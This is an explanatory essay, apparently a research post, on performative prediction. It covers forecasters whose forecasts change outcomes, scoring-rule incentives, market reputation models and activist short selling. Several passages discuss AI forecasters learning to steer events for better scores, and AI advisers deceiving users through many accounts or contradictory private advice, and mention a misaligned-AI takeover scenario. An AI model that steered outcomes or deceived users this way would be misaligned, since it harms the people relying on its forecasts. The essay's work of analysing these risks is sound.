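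A client could in principle choose a score that makes g/g′ tiny. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this works for yes-or-no questions, but only if the penalty for a given error varies enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small for a given level of influence. Other proposals change what the forecaster reports. Boeken and colleagues, for example, study conditional forecasts.

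### How large the errors get

To gauge the size of the problem, Oesterheld and colleagues computed the highest-scoring forecasts in some artificial worlds. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line response curves, with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst of these forecasts were as inaccurate as the theory allows. At a slope of 0.25, the limit under the quadratic score is 12.5 percentage points. A forecaster whose only honest report is 83.3 per cent reaches that limit by forecasting 100 per cent, because the true probability is then 87.5 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the worst error at this slope is about 5 points. With steeper slopes the errors shrink again, because the true probability moves closer to the forecast, and the forecast cannot go above 100 per cent.

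They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the best forecast for 948 of them within a two-minute time limit. The average distance between the forecast and the truth was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138.

These errors correlated more strongly with how far the honest forecast lay from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41) than with the amount of influence (0.31). This fits the formula for the quadratic score, where the misstatement grows as the forecast moves away from 50 per cent.

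The random functions behind these figures give the forecaster extraordinary influence, because announcing one outcome as certain leads to probabilities completely unrelated to those that follow from announcing another. The figures therefore don't estimate a real forecaster's error, but they suggest that where forecasts matter that much, dishonesty would be routine and often large enough to notice.

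### Inaccurate forecasts and bad outcomes

In the bank example, the more accurate forecast does more harm. An auditor who checked only accuracy would object to a forecast of a 3 per cent chance of failure, which the bank would probably survive, and approve a forecast of 90 per cent, which would probably cause the bank to fail.

Even if the newspaper could force its system to publish only honest forecasts, the system would still have to choose among 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event, the honest forecast with the best expected score under a strictly proper rule is always either the lowest or the highest fixed point. If the rule is symmetric between the two outcomes, the best forecast is whichever of these is closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Here 10 and 90 per cent tie, so a tiny change in the curve would determine which one the system publishes,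 and therefore what happens to the bank.

A proper score can also treat the outcomes differently. For example, the client could add a fixed bonus if the bank survives. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, it gives no reason to misreport an event that the forecaster cannot influence. In the bank example, where the forecaster does have influence, a bonus of 0.06 would be enough to make the 3 per cent forecast more profitable than the forecast of certain failure. But the client has to decide in advance which outcome is better, which is easy for a bank run and much harder for an election.

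The most alarming version of the worry, given in the earlier post, is that the most predictable worlds may be ones where people are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. Bringing about such a world would take a forecaster with vast influence over a great many questions. Predictability doesn't always lead to disaster either, since a bank that nobody doubts is just as predictable as one that everybody has fled. The theorems support the more modest claim that the score ranks outcomes by their certainty, regardless of whether they are good.

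Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, however people react to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. This answers Morgenstern more strongly than the papers of 1954 did, because it covers reactions that change abruptly with a small change in the forecast, and it gives a method for finding the forecasts. But Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be as bad as any available, in that they explain none of the differences between cases.

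Suppose that pupils believe whatever their school forecasts about them, and that every forecast comes true. If the school gives every pupil a 50 per cent chance of graduating, half of them graduate, and if it gives every pupil a 100 per cent chance, they all do. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases. Anyone reading its records would see an excellent forecaster, and no sign that the forecasts had affected how many pupils graduated.

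Perdomo judges how bad a result is by its prediction error, so he would rank the school's 50 per cent forecast below its 100 per cent forecast, and most parents would agree. In the bank example, he would likewise rank 60 per cent below 90 per cent, though depositors would disagree.

### Does a forecaster know its own influence?

The most doubtful premise is that the forecaster knows how people will react. Developers usually train AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight before June 2024. The model must answer using only information from before the question's date. By the time of training, the flight has either happened or not, so the model's answer can't affect it. A system trained only on such questions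 is therefore never rewarded for steering.

A forecaster paid only for accuracy may still learn a lot about how people react to forecasts, since newspapers and economics journals are full of examples. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a system that has this knowledge but only tries to match its forecast to what it expects to happen. Each time it settles on a forecast, its expectations change and it has to revise the forecast. It can therefore stop only at a fixed point, where the forecast matches what the system expects to happen once that forecast is made. Treutlein and Hudson had explored this idea earlier in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

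The paper compares the situation to a game in which one player chooses the forecast to match the world and the other sets the world in response to the forecast. If they move at the same time, the forecast is honest in every equilibrium. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it picks the performatively optimal forecast, meaning the one that scores best once the world has responded to it. The original argument assumes this second kind of game, and training on settled questions gives a system no practice at it.

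This protection is weaker for systems that developers train on live questions, where the forecast can reach people before the event. The result then depends on the training method. One method takes the outcome as given and adjusts the forecast towards it. If a run happened, the system learns that it should have given a higher probability. This leads to fixed points, because the system gets no credit for having caused the run. Another method, common in reinforcement learning, tries out different forecasts and reinforces the ones that scored well, even if they did so by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues say that this method would lead to performatively optimal forecasts.

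Developers could also bring the incentive back by accident. If they train several versions of a forecaster and keep the one with the best live record, they will tend to select a version that steers, even if no training step rewarded steering.

Lee and colleagues argue for training forecasters on a much larger scale, with data from prediction markets, public statistics and the news, and they list self-fulfilling predictions as one of the challenges. They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning improved forecasting. Reinforcement learning on questions that are already settled should not encourage steering. It would be riskier on questions that are still open, particularly if the forecasts were public and many people trusted them.

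### One forecast among many

A forecaster may know how much it influences events and still have very little influence. According to the formula, the misstatement shrinks in proportion to that influence. If moving the forecast from 0 to 100 per cent would steadily change the true probability by a total of only one percentage point, the best forecast under the quadratic score is wrong by at most half a point. Most forecasts on most subjects probably have similarly little influence.

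The earlier post argues that an oracle's influence may add up over many predictions, or when it predicts among many possible outcomes, though it may not be able to change much with one yes-or-no prediction. This is plausible, but the post doesn't prove it, and the theorems about a single forecast are of little help in understanding a system that steers thousands of related ones.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, reduce each forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market as an average of traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, with a proper scoring rule determining each trader's pay. In equilibrium, the usual limit on how far a trader misreports is multiplied by that share. A trader with 1 per cent of the capital therefore has almost no reason to misreport, and if every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to a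 fixed point.

One large trader can make a market's forecast inaccurate. Suppose the crowdfunding forecast came from a market where one trader held half the capital and thousands of small traders held the rest. The large trader would report 58.7 per cent and the small ones 57.4 per cent, and the market's forecast would be 58.1 per cent. The small traders would be right, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that, oddly, individual forecasts can be better than the market's. They add that this might stop being true if everyone started following the small traders instead.

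The model also leaves out bets traders hold elsewhere and assumes everybody knows the response curve. Even so, it gives a reason to expect many small traders in a market to be more honest than a single influential forecaster with the same information.

### Honest forecasts and the choice between them

Training can have the same effect as a market of small traders if it never gives the forecaster credit for changing the outcome. One way is to judge the forecaster by its regret, which is how much better it could have done with different forecasts if the outcomes had stayed the same. A forecaster with low regret therefore has to be accurate but doesn't have to find the most predictable future. In their model, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average error does.

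Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, have since shown that honest behaviour of this kind is surprisingly easy to reach. They study "no-regret" algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best single model would have done on the data that arrived. Many ordinary training methods are no-regret, including standard forms of gradient descent. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer picks at random among the versions that such an algorithm produces during training, the resulting mixture is performatively stable, so the developer has no reason to retrain.

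The proof requires no assumption about how people react. It also extends to several forecasters who share an audience, and a similar result holds when people remember earlier forecasts. The proof applies to the example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest, the predictions approach one half.

These methods make forecasts honest, but they don't ensure that the forecasts lead to good outcomes. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper retrains its system after each round so that each new forecast equals the probability that the last one produced. If the first forecast is 59 per cent, later forecasts drift down to 10 per cent. If it is 61 per cent, they climb to 90 per cent. A two-point difference at the start, which might come from a quirk in the early data, determines whether the bank is likely to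 survive.

Oesterheld and colleagues still think such a system would likely be safer than one that maximises its score, because its forecasts are honest and nothing optimises the choice between them. That seems right, since a choice left to accident is at least not systematically drawn to extremes. But this safety is limited. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open when stable solutions are also optimal.

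A client could combine the two safeguards by training the system to report fixed points and then consulting it only on questions that have a single fixed point with an acceptable outcome. But to identify those questions, the client would need to know how people react to every possible forecast, which only the forecaster knows in the original model.

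## What changes when the publisher also holds a stake

A forecaster who is paid by a proper scoring rule and has no influence on an event still has a reason to misreport its probability if they also own shares whose price responds to the forecast.

### A small stake and a proper score

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a regulator will approve a company's new drug, and the regulator ignores forecasts. A client pays the analyst B[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the forecast probability of approval, x is 1 if the regulator approves the drug and 0 if not, and B is the maximum payment. The analyst believes the probability of approval is p, owns k of the company's shares, and plans to sell them just after publishing. Traders who read the forecast push the share price up by λ × r, so λ is the difference in price between a forecast of 0 and a forecast of 100 per cent.

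Leaving out the terms that don't depend on the forecast, the analyst's expected payoff is:

kλr − B(r − p)²

The slope of this is kλ − 2B(r − p), which is zero at:

r = p + kλ/(2B)

If p is 0.30, B is $1,000, k is 1,000 shares and λ is $0.20, the best report is 0.30 + 200/2,000 = 0.40. Reporting 0.40 instead of 0.30 lowers the expected score payment by $10 but raises the share price by two cents, which is worth $20 on 1,000 shares. Raising the report to 0.50 would cost another $30 and add only $20. An analyst with a short position of the same size would report 0.20. Under the version of the quadratic score that Oesterheld and colleagues use, errors cost twice as much, so the analyst with 1,000 shares would report 0.35.

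Any stake, however small, gives the analyst an incentive to exaggerate. The first percentage point of exaggeration costs the analyst 10 cents and earns $2. The second costs another 30 cents and earns another $2. The cost starts from nothing because the expected score is flat at its peak, the honest report, so a tiny movement away from it barely lowers the score. This is true of every smooth proper score. An analyst with one share instead of 1,000 would still do best by reporting 30.01 per cent, although the gain would be too small for most people to act on.

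The client can shrink the tilt by raising B but can't remove it. To keep the tilt below one percentage point, B has to be at least 50 times kλ. For a single forecast, that is $10,000 for the analyst with 1,000 shares and $10 million for one with a million shares.

Readers who know k, λ and B could subtract ten points from the forecast. The analyst would then gain nothing by exaggerating but would have to keep doing it, because readers would assume that an analyst who honestly reported 30 per cent believed 20. This correction fails if readers don't know the position's size or whether it is long or short. It also fails if the position is very large. With 10,000 shares, the analyst's best report is 100 per cent whatever the analyst believes, so readers learn nothing from it.

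### Forecasters who can cause the outcome

Some forecasters can act directly to change the event they are forecasting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worry about prediction markets on events such as terrorist attacks, where a trader might profit by helping to cause the event. Their model has a principal, who pays for the forecasts and prefers some outcomes to others, and forecasters who can change the probabilities of those outcomes. They call a payment rule principal-aligned if it never rewards an action that makes the principal worse off, and they identify which proper scoring rules have this property.

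For example, suppose an employer uses the drug analyst's payment formula, again with B at $1,000, to pay an engineer for forecasting whether a project will finish late. If the engineer thinks the chance is 10 per cent, an honest forecast earns $910 on average. By secretly sabotaging the project and forecasting a certain delay, the engineer would earn $1,000. The employer can fix this by adding a $1,000 bonus if the project finishes on time. If p is the probability of delay, the expected pay for an honest forecast is then $1,000 × [1 + (1 − p)²], which falls as p rises. A smaller bonus might stop this sabotage, but it would still reward an engineer for turning a very likely delay into a certain one.

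Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism costs in the worst case roughly n times as much as an unaligned one. Intuitively, any of the forecasters might be able to cause the harm, so the principal has to give each of them a reason not to. They find a similar overpayment when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

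The engineer's bonus offsets only the temptation that the score itself creates. The engineer might also have a short position that would pay $5,000 if there is a delay. Sabotage would then raise the position's expected value by $4,500 and lower the engineer's expected pay from the employer by only $810. The employer would have to know about the position to choose a large enough bonus.

### A guru with a reputation

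No one scores the accuracy of most people who publish opinions about shares. If anything restrains them, it is the risk that readers will stop believing them. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) examined how well this risk restrains "gurus" who have private information and can trade around their own announcements.

*Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) describes a model in which a share will turn out to be worth either one or zero. A guru receives a private signal about which it will be, and the signal is right with a known probability above one half. The guru then makes a public announcement, which may be a lie. The audience is rational and knows this, but it also thinks the guru may be someone who always tells the truth.

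A simplified version shows the temptation. The share is worth either $100 or nothing, the guru's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and the price equals the audience's estimate of the share's value. The audience thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the announcement matches the signal. The guru receives a good signal, so the share is worth $80 on average. The guru then buys just after the announcement.

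| Announcement | Price afterwards | Average value | Guru's expected gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news (true) | $74 | $80 | $6 |
| Bad news (false) | $26 | $80 | $54 |

The lie earns the guru nine times as much as the truth would, because the audience has already put most of the news into the price and a truthful guru profits only from whatever distrust remains. Lying pays better whenever the audience thinks the announcement is more likely to be true than false. So if there is only one round and no guru is honest by nature, the audience should ignore the announcement. Klumpp explains that the audience can believe the guru only if there is a significant chance that the guru is honest by nature or if the game is repeated.

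In a repeated game, an opportunistic guru has to mix truth and lies. If the audience expected an opportunist to lie every time, a single correct call would look like strong evidence of honesty, so the guru could tell the truth now to make a bigger lie believable later. If the audience expected an opportunist to tell the truth every time, it would blame any wrong call on bad luck, and the guru would lie because he could do so without losing trust.

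A guru loses less trust by lying when honest gurus make mistakes more often. If honest gurus' signals were always right, one false announcement would expose an opportunist. Suppose the audience starts out 90 per cent confident that the guru is honest and assumes that an opportunist always lies. One wrong call then lowers the audience's confidence to 69 per cent if honest gurus are right 80 per cent of the time, but only to 86 per cent if they are right 60 per cent of the time.

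If the guru lies every time, the audience's confidence falls below one half after about three lies on average in the first case and about 30 in the second. Each lie earns less in the second case, because the guru knows less about the true value, but the guru can tell many more of them. Ignoring interest, the lies earn a total of at most $200 a share in the first case and at least $300 in the second. In this example at least, a mediocre forecaster can earn more by lying than a good one can.

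Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out" because information is noisy, and they see this as a case for restricting insiders' trading.

### How long the deception can last

Someone who is "never fully found out" can still eventually lose everybody's trust. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that a long-lived player whose actions others observe only imperfectly can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be in the player's interest if everyone knew the player's type. As beliefs settle down, a single small deviation does the player almost no harm, so the player keeps deviating, and the accumulated deviations reveal the player's type. They note that the guru in Benabou and Laroque's model also eventually reveals their type, at least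 when behaviour depends only on the current reputation. At any given date, though, the audience is still not certain, and the guru may have made a lot of money by then.

*Optimal Noise in Asset-Price Manipulation* (Law, 2021) argues that manipulation can last indefinitely if the guru can exaggerate instead of simply lying. In the model, a guru with inside knowledge that a company's dividend will rise by 0.6 might announce 0.7. The announcement still contains useful information, so investors are better off using it than ignoring it, even though they know it is noisy.

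In Law's example, an insider knows that a $9 share will be worth $10. The insider buys at $9, exaggerates the good news so that the price rises to $11, sells, and then sells short at $11 and covers at $10. The profit is $3 a share instead of the $1 from buying and waiting. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the insider chooses how noisy to be on average and then adds the noise at random. An insider who could choose each announcement separately would be tempted to exaggerate more than investors expected, and would probably lose some of their trust.

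A related model suggests that the most trusted publishers may be the most dangerous. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who always wants the same response, such as a seller who wants people to buy whether or not the product is good. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a sender with a very high reputation always claims that the product is good, and people still believe it. The sender has little to gain from more trust, so it exploits the trust it has. At lower reputations, the sender mixes truth and lies. The sender is more like a promoter who only ever owns shares than a guru who can profit from a movement in either direction.

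### Trading on content and trading on impact

A publisher with a position can make money by trading on the content of its analysis, expecting the price to reach the true value once everyone knows the facts. It can also trade on the analysis's impact, expecting the price to jump when people read it.

The drug analyst's tilt comes entirely from impact. If the analyst buys before publishing and holds the shares until the regulator has decided, the profit is k(V − P₀), where P₀ is the purchase price and V is the final value of a share. The forecast r doesn't appear in this formula, so the analyst does best to report 30 per cent. Holding a share until its value is known isn't enough by itself, because the lying guru does this too, after buying at a price that the lie has pushed down. A trade rests on content alone only if the publisher's message has moved neither the buying price nor the selling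 price away from the true value.

Even a long holding period helps only if publication doesn't change the asset's true value. If a report causes a run on a bank, a short seller can keep the position open for any length of time and still profit from the damage the report caused.

The distinction is hardest to apply when a report is true but the price overreacts. Suppose a short seller finds an accounting error that means a $60 share is worth only $57, and publishes an accurate report. Readers panic, the price drops to $48, and a month later it is back at $57. A short seller who covers at $48 makes $12 a share, of which $3 comes from the content and $9 from the overreaction. The short seller could make another $9 a share by then buying at $48 and holding for the month.

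Klumpp describes a 2003 model by Van Bommel in which an informed trader makes this kind of double profit even though the trader cannot lie. The trader chooses how much to disclose, market noise sometimes makes the price overshoot, and the trader profits first from the disclosure and then from the correction. Requiring publishers to tell the truth would therefore not stop them from trading on the impact of what they publish.

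The short seller in the example was not steering if they would have published the same report without a position, even though most of the profit came from impact. They were steering if they left out the company's large cash reserves because mentioning them would have calmed people. The price chart looks the same in both cases. A price reversal doesn't prove there was an overreaction either, since the company may have fixed the problem or published good news in the meantime. This complicates any study of real short reports.

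Competition can make a publisher who trades easier to trust. In Klumpp's model, many traders receive independent signals and make announcements between two rounds of trading. If there are enough traders and little random trading, there is an equilibrium in which each trader truthfully says whether their signal is good or bad. No single announcement moves the price much, and together the announcements bring it close to the true value. A trader with good news therefore does best to buy first and then tell the truth, which raises the price slightly. But readers still can't believe traders' claims about how sure they are, because everyone who has bought wants to sound certain.

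### Which assumptions change for an AI publisher?

These models describe human traders and institutions, so what follows about AI systems is inference. The stake could belong to the AI system, if its developer trains it on trading profits, or to an operator who chooses which of its outputs to publish.

The guru has one name and one record, whereas someone using AI could run thousands of accounts and abandon those that do badly. If 1,024 accounts each make ten random calls on whether a share will rise or fall, on average one will get all ten right. A reader who sees only that account, and is wondering whether its calls come from guessing or from an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, would raise the odds of expertise more than a hundredfold. People ran versions of this trick long before AI, but writing convincing analysis used to take a lot of work.

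Punishment is also weaker when a sender can easily change identities. In Lukyanov's *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (2025), the receiver can inspect the sender, and a detected deception either ends the relationship or leads to a period of punishment. Neither would deter a sender who could come back the next day under another name. A large AI company, however, can't easily discard its brand, and it may have more to lose from one exposed lie than any individual guru.

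An AI publisher's record may stop being informative when its developer updates the model, even if the name stays the same. According to Law, a guru in Benabou and Laroque's model can keep manipulating prices only if gurus sometimes change type, so that a known opportunist might have become honest. Cripps and colleagues likewise suggest that models of lasting reputations need something to keep renewing the uncertainty about types. Regular updates could renew that uncertainty, giving users who had learned to distrust last year's version a reason to give the new one a chance. Users who trusted the old version might also be wrong to trust the new one.

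Speed could either weaken or strengthen the loss of trust as a deterrent to lying. The guru's audience finds out whether one announcement was right before hearing the next. An AI system could publish a thousand announcements before anyone could check the first, so the loss of trust would come too late to deter any of them. But a system that makes many predictions about the next hour soon builds up a long record. If somebody keeps track, the 30 lies that a human guru might spread over several years could all be exposed in a day.

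Perhaps the biggest difference is that one model can advise a great many people at once. Klumpp's traders are honest about direction because each has independent information and little effect on the price. A thousand advisers that run on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes and move the price together. More influence means a larger λ in the stake formula. If the drug forecast moved the price by up to $2 instead of 20 cents, the best report for the same 1,000 shares would rise from 40 to 100 per cent.

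An AI adviser can also answer in private. The guru's announcements are public, so anyone can compare them with what happened. But a chatbot could advise some users to buy a share and others to sell it, and no user would see enough of its answers to notice.

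## Activist short selling: the evidence and the ethical dispute

Activist short sellers, who bet against a company and then publish a critical report on it, are probably the closest real-world counterparts to the gurus in these models. Researchers have tracked share prices after more than a thousand of these reports.

### From research to covering

A short seller's campaign starts with research. In January 2023 the US firm Hindenburg Research published a report accusing Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, of stock manipulation and accounting fraud. The report ran to 106 pages and had 720 citations, according to the firm's *Adani Update* (2024).

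Before publishing, the activist shorts the shares or buys put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so gain value when the share price falls. The activist then posts the report online, says that it has a short position, and sometimes names a price to which it thinks the shares should fall.

HEC Paris' *How Activist Short Sellers Move a Stock* describes a study by Madelaine, Paugam and colleagues of 1,237 campaigns from 2010 to 2018. On average, shares fell about 5 per cent over the day of the report and the next trading day. They fell a further 1.4 percentage points if the report included a target price.

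Finally, the activist covers some or all of the position. In *The Dark Money Secretly Bankrolling Activist Short-Sellers* (Celarier, 2020), one short seller said that most activists would not be viable if they didn't close a decent part of their position while trading was heavy. By the second day, he said, "the company comes back with everything they've got".

Small short sellers publish because they often can't afford to hold a short position until the market notices a problem. Ljungqvist and Qian studied 124 US campaigns between 2006 and 2011 in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016). They found that small investors got around this constraint by revealing what they knew, which led existing shareholders to sell. Views of the targets' regulatory filings also jumped, so some readers seem to have checked the evidence.

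An activist short seller's plan can fail on the first day. Zhao's *How Can Bad News Increase Price* reports that the target's share price initially rises after about 30 per cent of attacks. Short squeezes seem to be a major reason. In a squeeze, a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back, which pushes the price up further.

### Who pays for the research

Many activists have little money of their own. Carson Block, who founded Muddy Waters, told Celarier that he had a negative net worth when he started. He gave his reports to a single hedge fund in return for a cut of its profit on the trade. Short sellers call such a fund a balance-sheet partner. It supplies capital, relationships with the banks that lend shares, and sometimes legal support, which Block says can cost up to $1 million. The fund can profit from the report without attracting publicity. Other funds give activists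 their research for free, hoping that publication will lower the price of a share they have already shorted.

The activist's cut ranges from 15 per cent for newcomers to 35 per cent for established firms, according to Aliaj, Agnew and Wiggins (2024) in *The undercover hedge funds financing activist short sellers*. India's securities regulator alleges that Hindenburg showed a draft of the Adani report to a US hedge fund, Kingdon Capital Management, nearly two months before publication. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Kingdon agreed in return to pay 30 per cent of its net profits from the trade. Aliaj and colleagues say Kingdon later negotiated this down to 25 per cent.

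Hindenburg said it made $4.1 million from its partner's trades and $31,000 from its own short position in Adani's US bonds, according to The News International's *Hindenburg denies Indian regulator's allegations*. Anyone who examined only Hindenburg's own trades would have missed more than 99 per cent of its gain.

### What happens to prices afterwards

In *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports*, Han and Lopez-Lira (2022) found that shares in companies targeted by short sellers' reports fell by an average of 4.9 per cent on the day of publication and another 18 per cent over the next 12 months, after adjusting for expected returns. The long-term fall was larger when large language models rated a report as more closely related to fraud, while claims that a share was merely overvalued had no predictive power.

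Activist short sellers' target prices are informative but much too low. Madelaine and colleagues found that larger predicted falls preceded larger actual falls for up to a year, but only about 10 per cent of shares reached the target within that time.

Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas looked specifically at accusations of fraud, and summarise their results in *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They reasoned that short sellers with better evidence would bet more before a report came out. A year later, the most heavily shorted targets had done 25 percentage points worse than those with little shorting. The heavily shorted targets were also more likely to have changed auditors, restated their accounts, faced a class action or lost their stock exchange listing. These outcomes are signs of trouble, but they don't prove the particular fraud alleged.

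In about a third of these campaigns, the share price fell and then rebounded within a five-day window, as would be expected if the report were false. But Ahn and colleagues found that the rebounds didn't last, and that these targets did no better than the others in the long run.

According to Zhao, about a third of initial falls reverse completely over a full quarter. These reversals are also weak evidence that the reports were false, because volatile shares often rise by chance. A share whose quarterly returns have a standard deviation of 25 per cent has roughly a 40 per cent chance of gaining at least 5 per cent in three months without any news.

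*Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers And The Future Stock Performance*, by the short seller Grizzly Research, covers 1,100 reports on 906 companies between January 2018 and August 2025. Targets that didn't sue did 29.4 per cent worse than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but their shares still rose by 15.8 per cent on average. The 24 that sued did 72 per cent worse than the index. Most activist targets are much smaller than the companies in the S&P 500, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the reports.

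A falling price does not show that a report was true, either. Grizzly Research counted eight of the lawsuits as ending in a settlement or ruling in the company's favour, and most of the companies that won or settled still did far worse than the index. One was Farmland Partners, a property company that sued a pseudonymous author in 2018. Two years later, the author told readers that the company had failed to answer his questions, and Celarier reports that he took the low share price as a sign that he was right. Companies reply that creditors and customers become wary after an attack, in which case the report itself may have caused some of the damage.

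### The dispute over "Short and Distort"

The best-known evidence of manipulation comes from *Short and Distort* (2020) by Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University. Mitts began with 14,730 articles on the investment website Seeking Alpha that recommended short positions between 2010 and 2017. He hired three online workers to check each author's profile, and classed an author as pseudonymous only if none of them found an identifiable person.

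He then dropped articles published within a week of an earlier one about the same company, and articles about companies worth less than $2 billion. Finally, he matched pseudonymous articles with real-name articles about companies of similar size, profit, industry and volatility. This left 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

Shares fell by about 1 per cent more than market movements would explain after both pseudonymous and real-name articles. About a third of the fall after the pseudonymous articles had disappeared by the fifth trading day, but no similar reversal followed the real-name articles.

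Mitts also found that just before publication, demand for puts rose relative to demand for call options, which gain value when a price rises. Two to five days after publication, trading shifted towards calls. Someone who knew a misleading article was about to appear would trade this way. Mitts admits he can't prove the authors were trading, but notes that hardly anyone else knew the articles were coming. He thinks the practice survives because discredited authors can return under new pseudonyms.

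Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, made several objections:

- Only 359 of the 1,720 articles, or 20.9 per cent, came from authors who disclosed a short position, and those articles show no V-shaped pattern.
- Most of the reversal came from articles published within ten days of an earnings announcement, when share prices and options trading are volatile anyway.
- The reversal disappears if the sample includes companies worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.
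- The $20.1 billion of mispricing that Mitts found is only 0.02 per cent of the companies' combined market value.

Block also challenged the paper's one detailed example. Shares in Insulet, a medical device company, fell 6.9 per cent around the time of an article published under the pen name SkyTides, then regained almost all of it within days. Block points out that shares in ten similar companies also fell at the time, by an average of 5.2 per cent on his figures. Those shares recovered less than half of their losses, so the industry's movements explain Insulet's fall better than they explain its rebound. But SkyTides sent Block a tax form showing a profit of only about $1,370 on Insulet options, which suggests the trades were too small to have caused the fall.

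Neither man is neutral. The Japan Times (2022) reports that several companies under attack by short sellers had hired Mitts as a consultant, work he said he stopped in April 2020. Block had received a search warrant in a federal investigation of short sellers, and Mitts was advising on that investigation.

Institutional Investor's *The DOJ's Short Seller Probe Was the Star of a Debate* describes Mitts's reply at a conference in Berkeley. He conceded that perhaps only 30 per cent of the authors were short, but argued that others might have hidden their positions, tipped off a trader, or taken a short seller's money to write the article. Block asked for evidence.

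The objection about earnings dates seems the most serious, because Mitts did not match articles on them. The objection about market value is weaker, since a tiny average effect on very large companies could still be worth a lot to someone holding options. The study gives some reason to suspect that people traded around pseudonymous articles, but it is much weaker evidence against activists who declare a short position and publish under a name whose reputation they want to protect.

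### The defence

Defenders of activist short selling argue that fraud is costly to find, that trading profits pay for the search, that readers know the author is biased, and that prices become more accurate as a result.

Finding fraud takes research and can lead to lawsuits and threats. Hindenburg's founder, Nathan Anderson, told Celarier that callers had threatened to murder him and his family. Going quietly to the authorities may achieve little. For example, Harry Markopolos, a former portfolio manager, warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme years before it collapsed.

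Few people besides short sellers have a reason to pay for fraud investigations. Shareholders lose money when a fraud comes to light, and Madelaine and colleagues found that analysts at banks and brokers tend to raise their own target prices when a short seller publishes a target price. But a short seller's profit depends on how far the price moves and how many shares they can short, and may have little to do with how much the public benefits. Exposing a serious fraud at a tiny company may not be profitable, while a weak allegation against a large, volatile one could be very profitable.

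The claim that readers know about the bias is only partly true. Hindenburg Research notes that it disclosed its short position in the first line of the Adani report. That told readers Hindenburg would profit if the price fell, but not how much money was at stake or when it would close the position. Readers may also make little use of such disclosures. Mitts cites a 2017 study by Campbell and colleagues, which found that investors did not treat activists' disclosed positions as evidence of bias.

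Fuller disclosure can also distract from the evidence. When Markopolos accused General Electric in 2019 of setting aside too little money for insurance claims, he disclosed that a hedge fund would pay him a share of its gains. The stock fell 14 per cent, but critics soon focused on his arrangement with the fund, and the price partly recovered. According to Celarier, the SEC warned General Electric in 2020 that it might take action over the same issues.

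The long-run studies support the defence that activist short selling makes prices more accurate when the activist alleges fraud, but they give it little support when the activist merely argues that a share is too expensive.

### The case against

Critics say that an activist can make money without being right, because the price falls on the first day and the truth may take years to emerge. Some of the fall may not be a response to the allegations. If traders have bought many puts, the dealers who sold them have to limit their own losses by shorting more shares as the price drops, which pushes the price down further. An investor quoted in Today in the Markets compares activists' methods to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema.

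Reputation limits lying to some extent. Madelaine and colleagues found that shares fell faster when the short seller's earlier price targets had been more accurate, so an inaccurate report should reduce the profit from the next one. But as the guru models show, that may not be enough to stop someone from lying occasionally.

Critics also argue that quick covering contradicts the activist's stated view. Marc Cohodes, himself a short seller, called it misleading to give investors a specific view and then, as Celarier quotes him, "profit from a trade in the opposite direction". Activists answer that they are managing risk. Someone can sincerely believe that a $45 share is worth $10 and still buy it back at $45, because borrowing shares is expensive and a short squeeze could ruin them. Covering is consistent with what they said about the company, but not with giving readers the impression that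 they are still betting on a fall, which was one of the issues in Andrew Left's trial.

It is unclear how common quick covering is. Ahn and colleagues found no systematic evidence of it after accusations of fraud, although some activists openly say they do it. Both could be true because share-lending data show the total number of shares on loan, so new short sellers could hide an activist's exit. Closing a put position might not show up in the data at all.

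The third complaint is that followers bear the loss. Judging by the averages, though, most shareholders who sell would have lost more by waiting. Madelaine and colleagues found that individual investors did badly partly because they didn't sell more when the predicted fall was larger, and sometimes bought shares instead.

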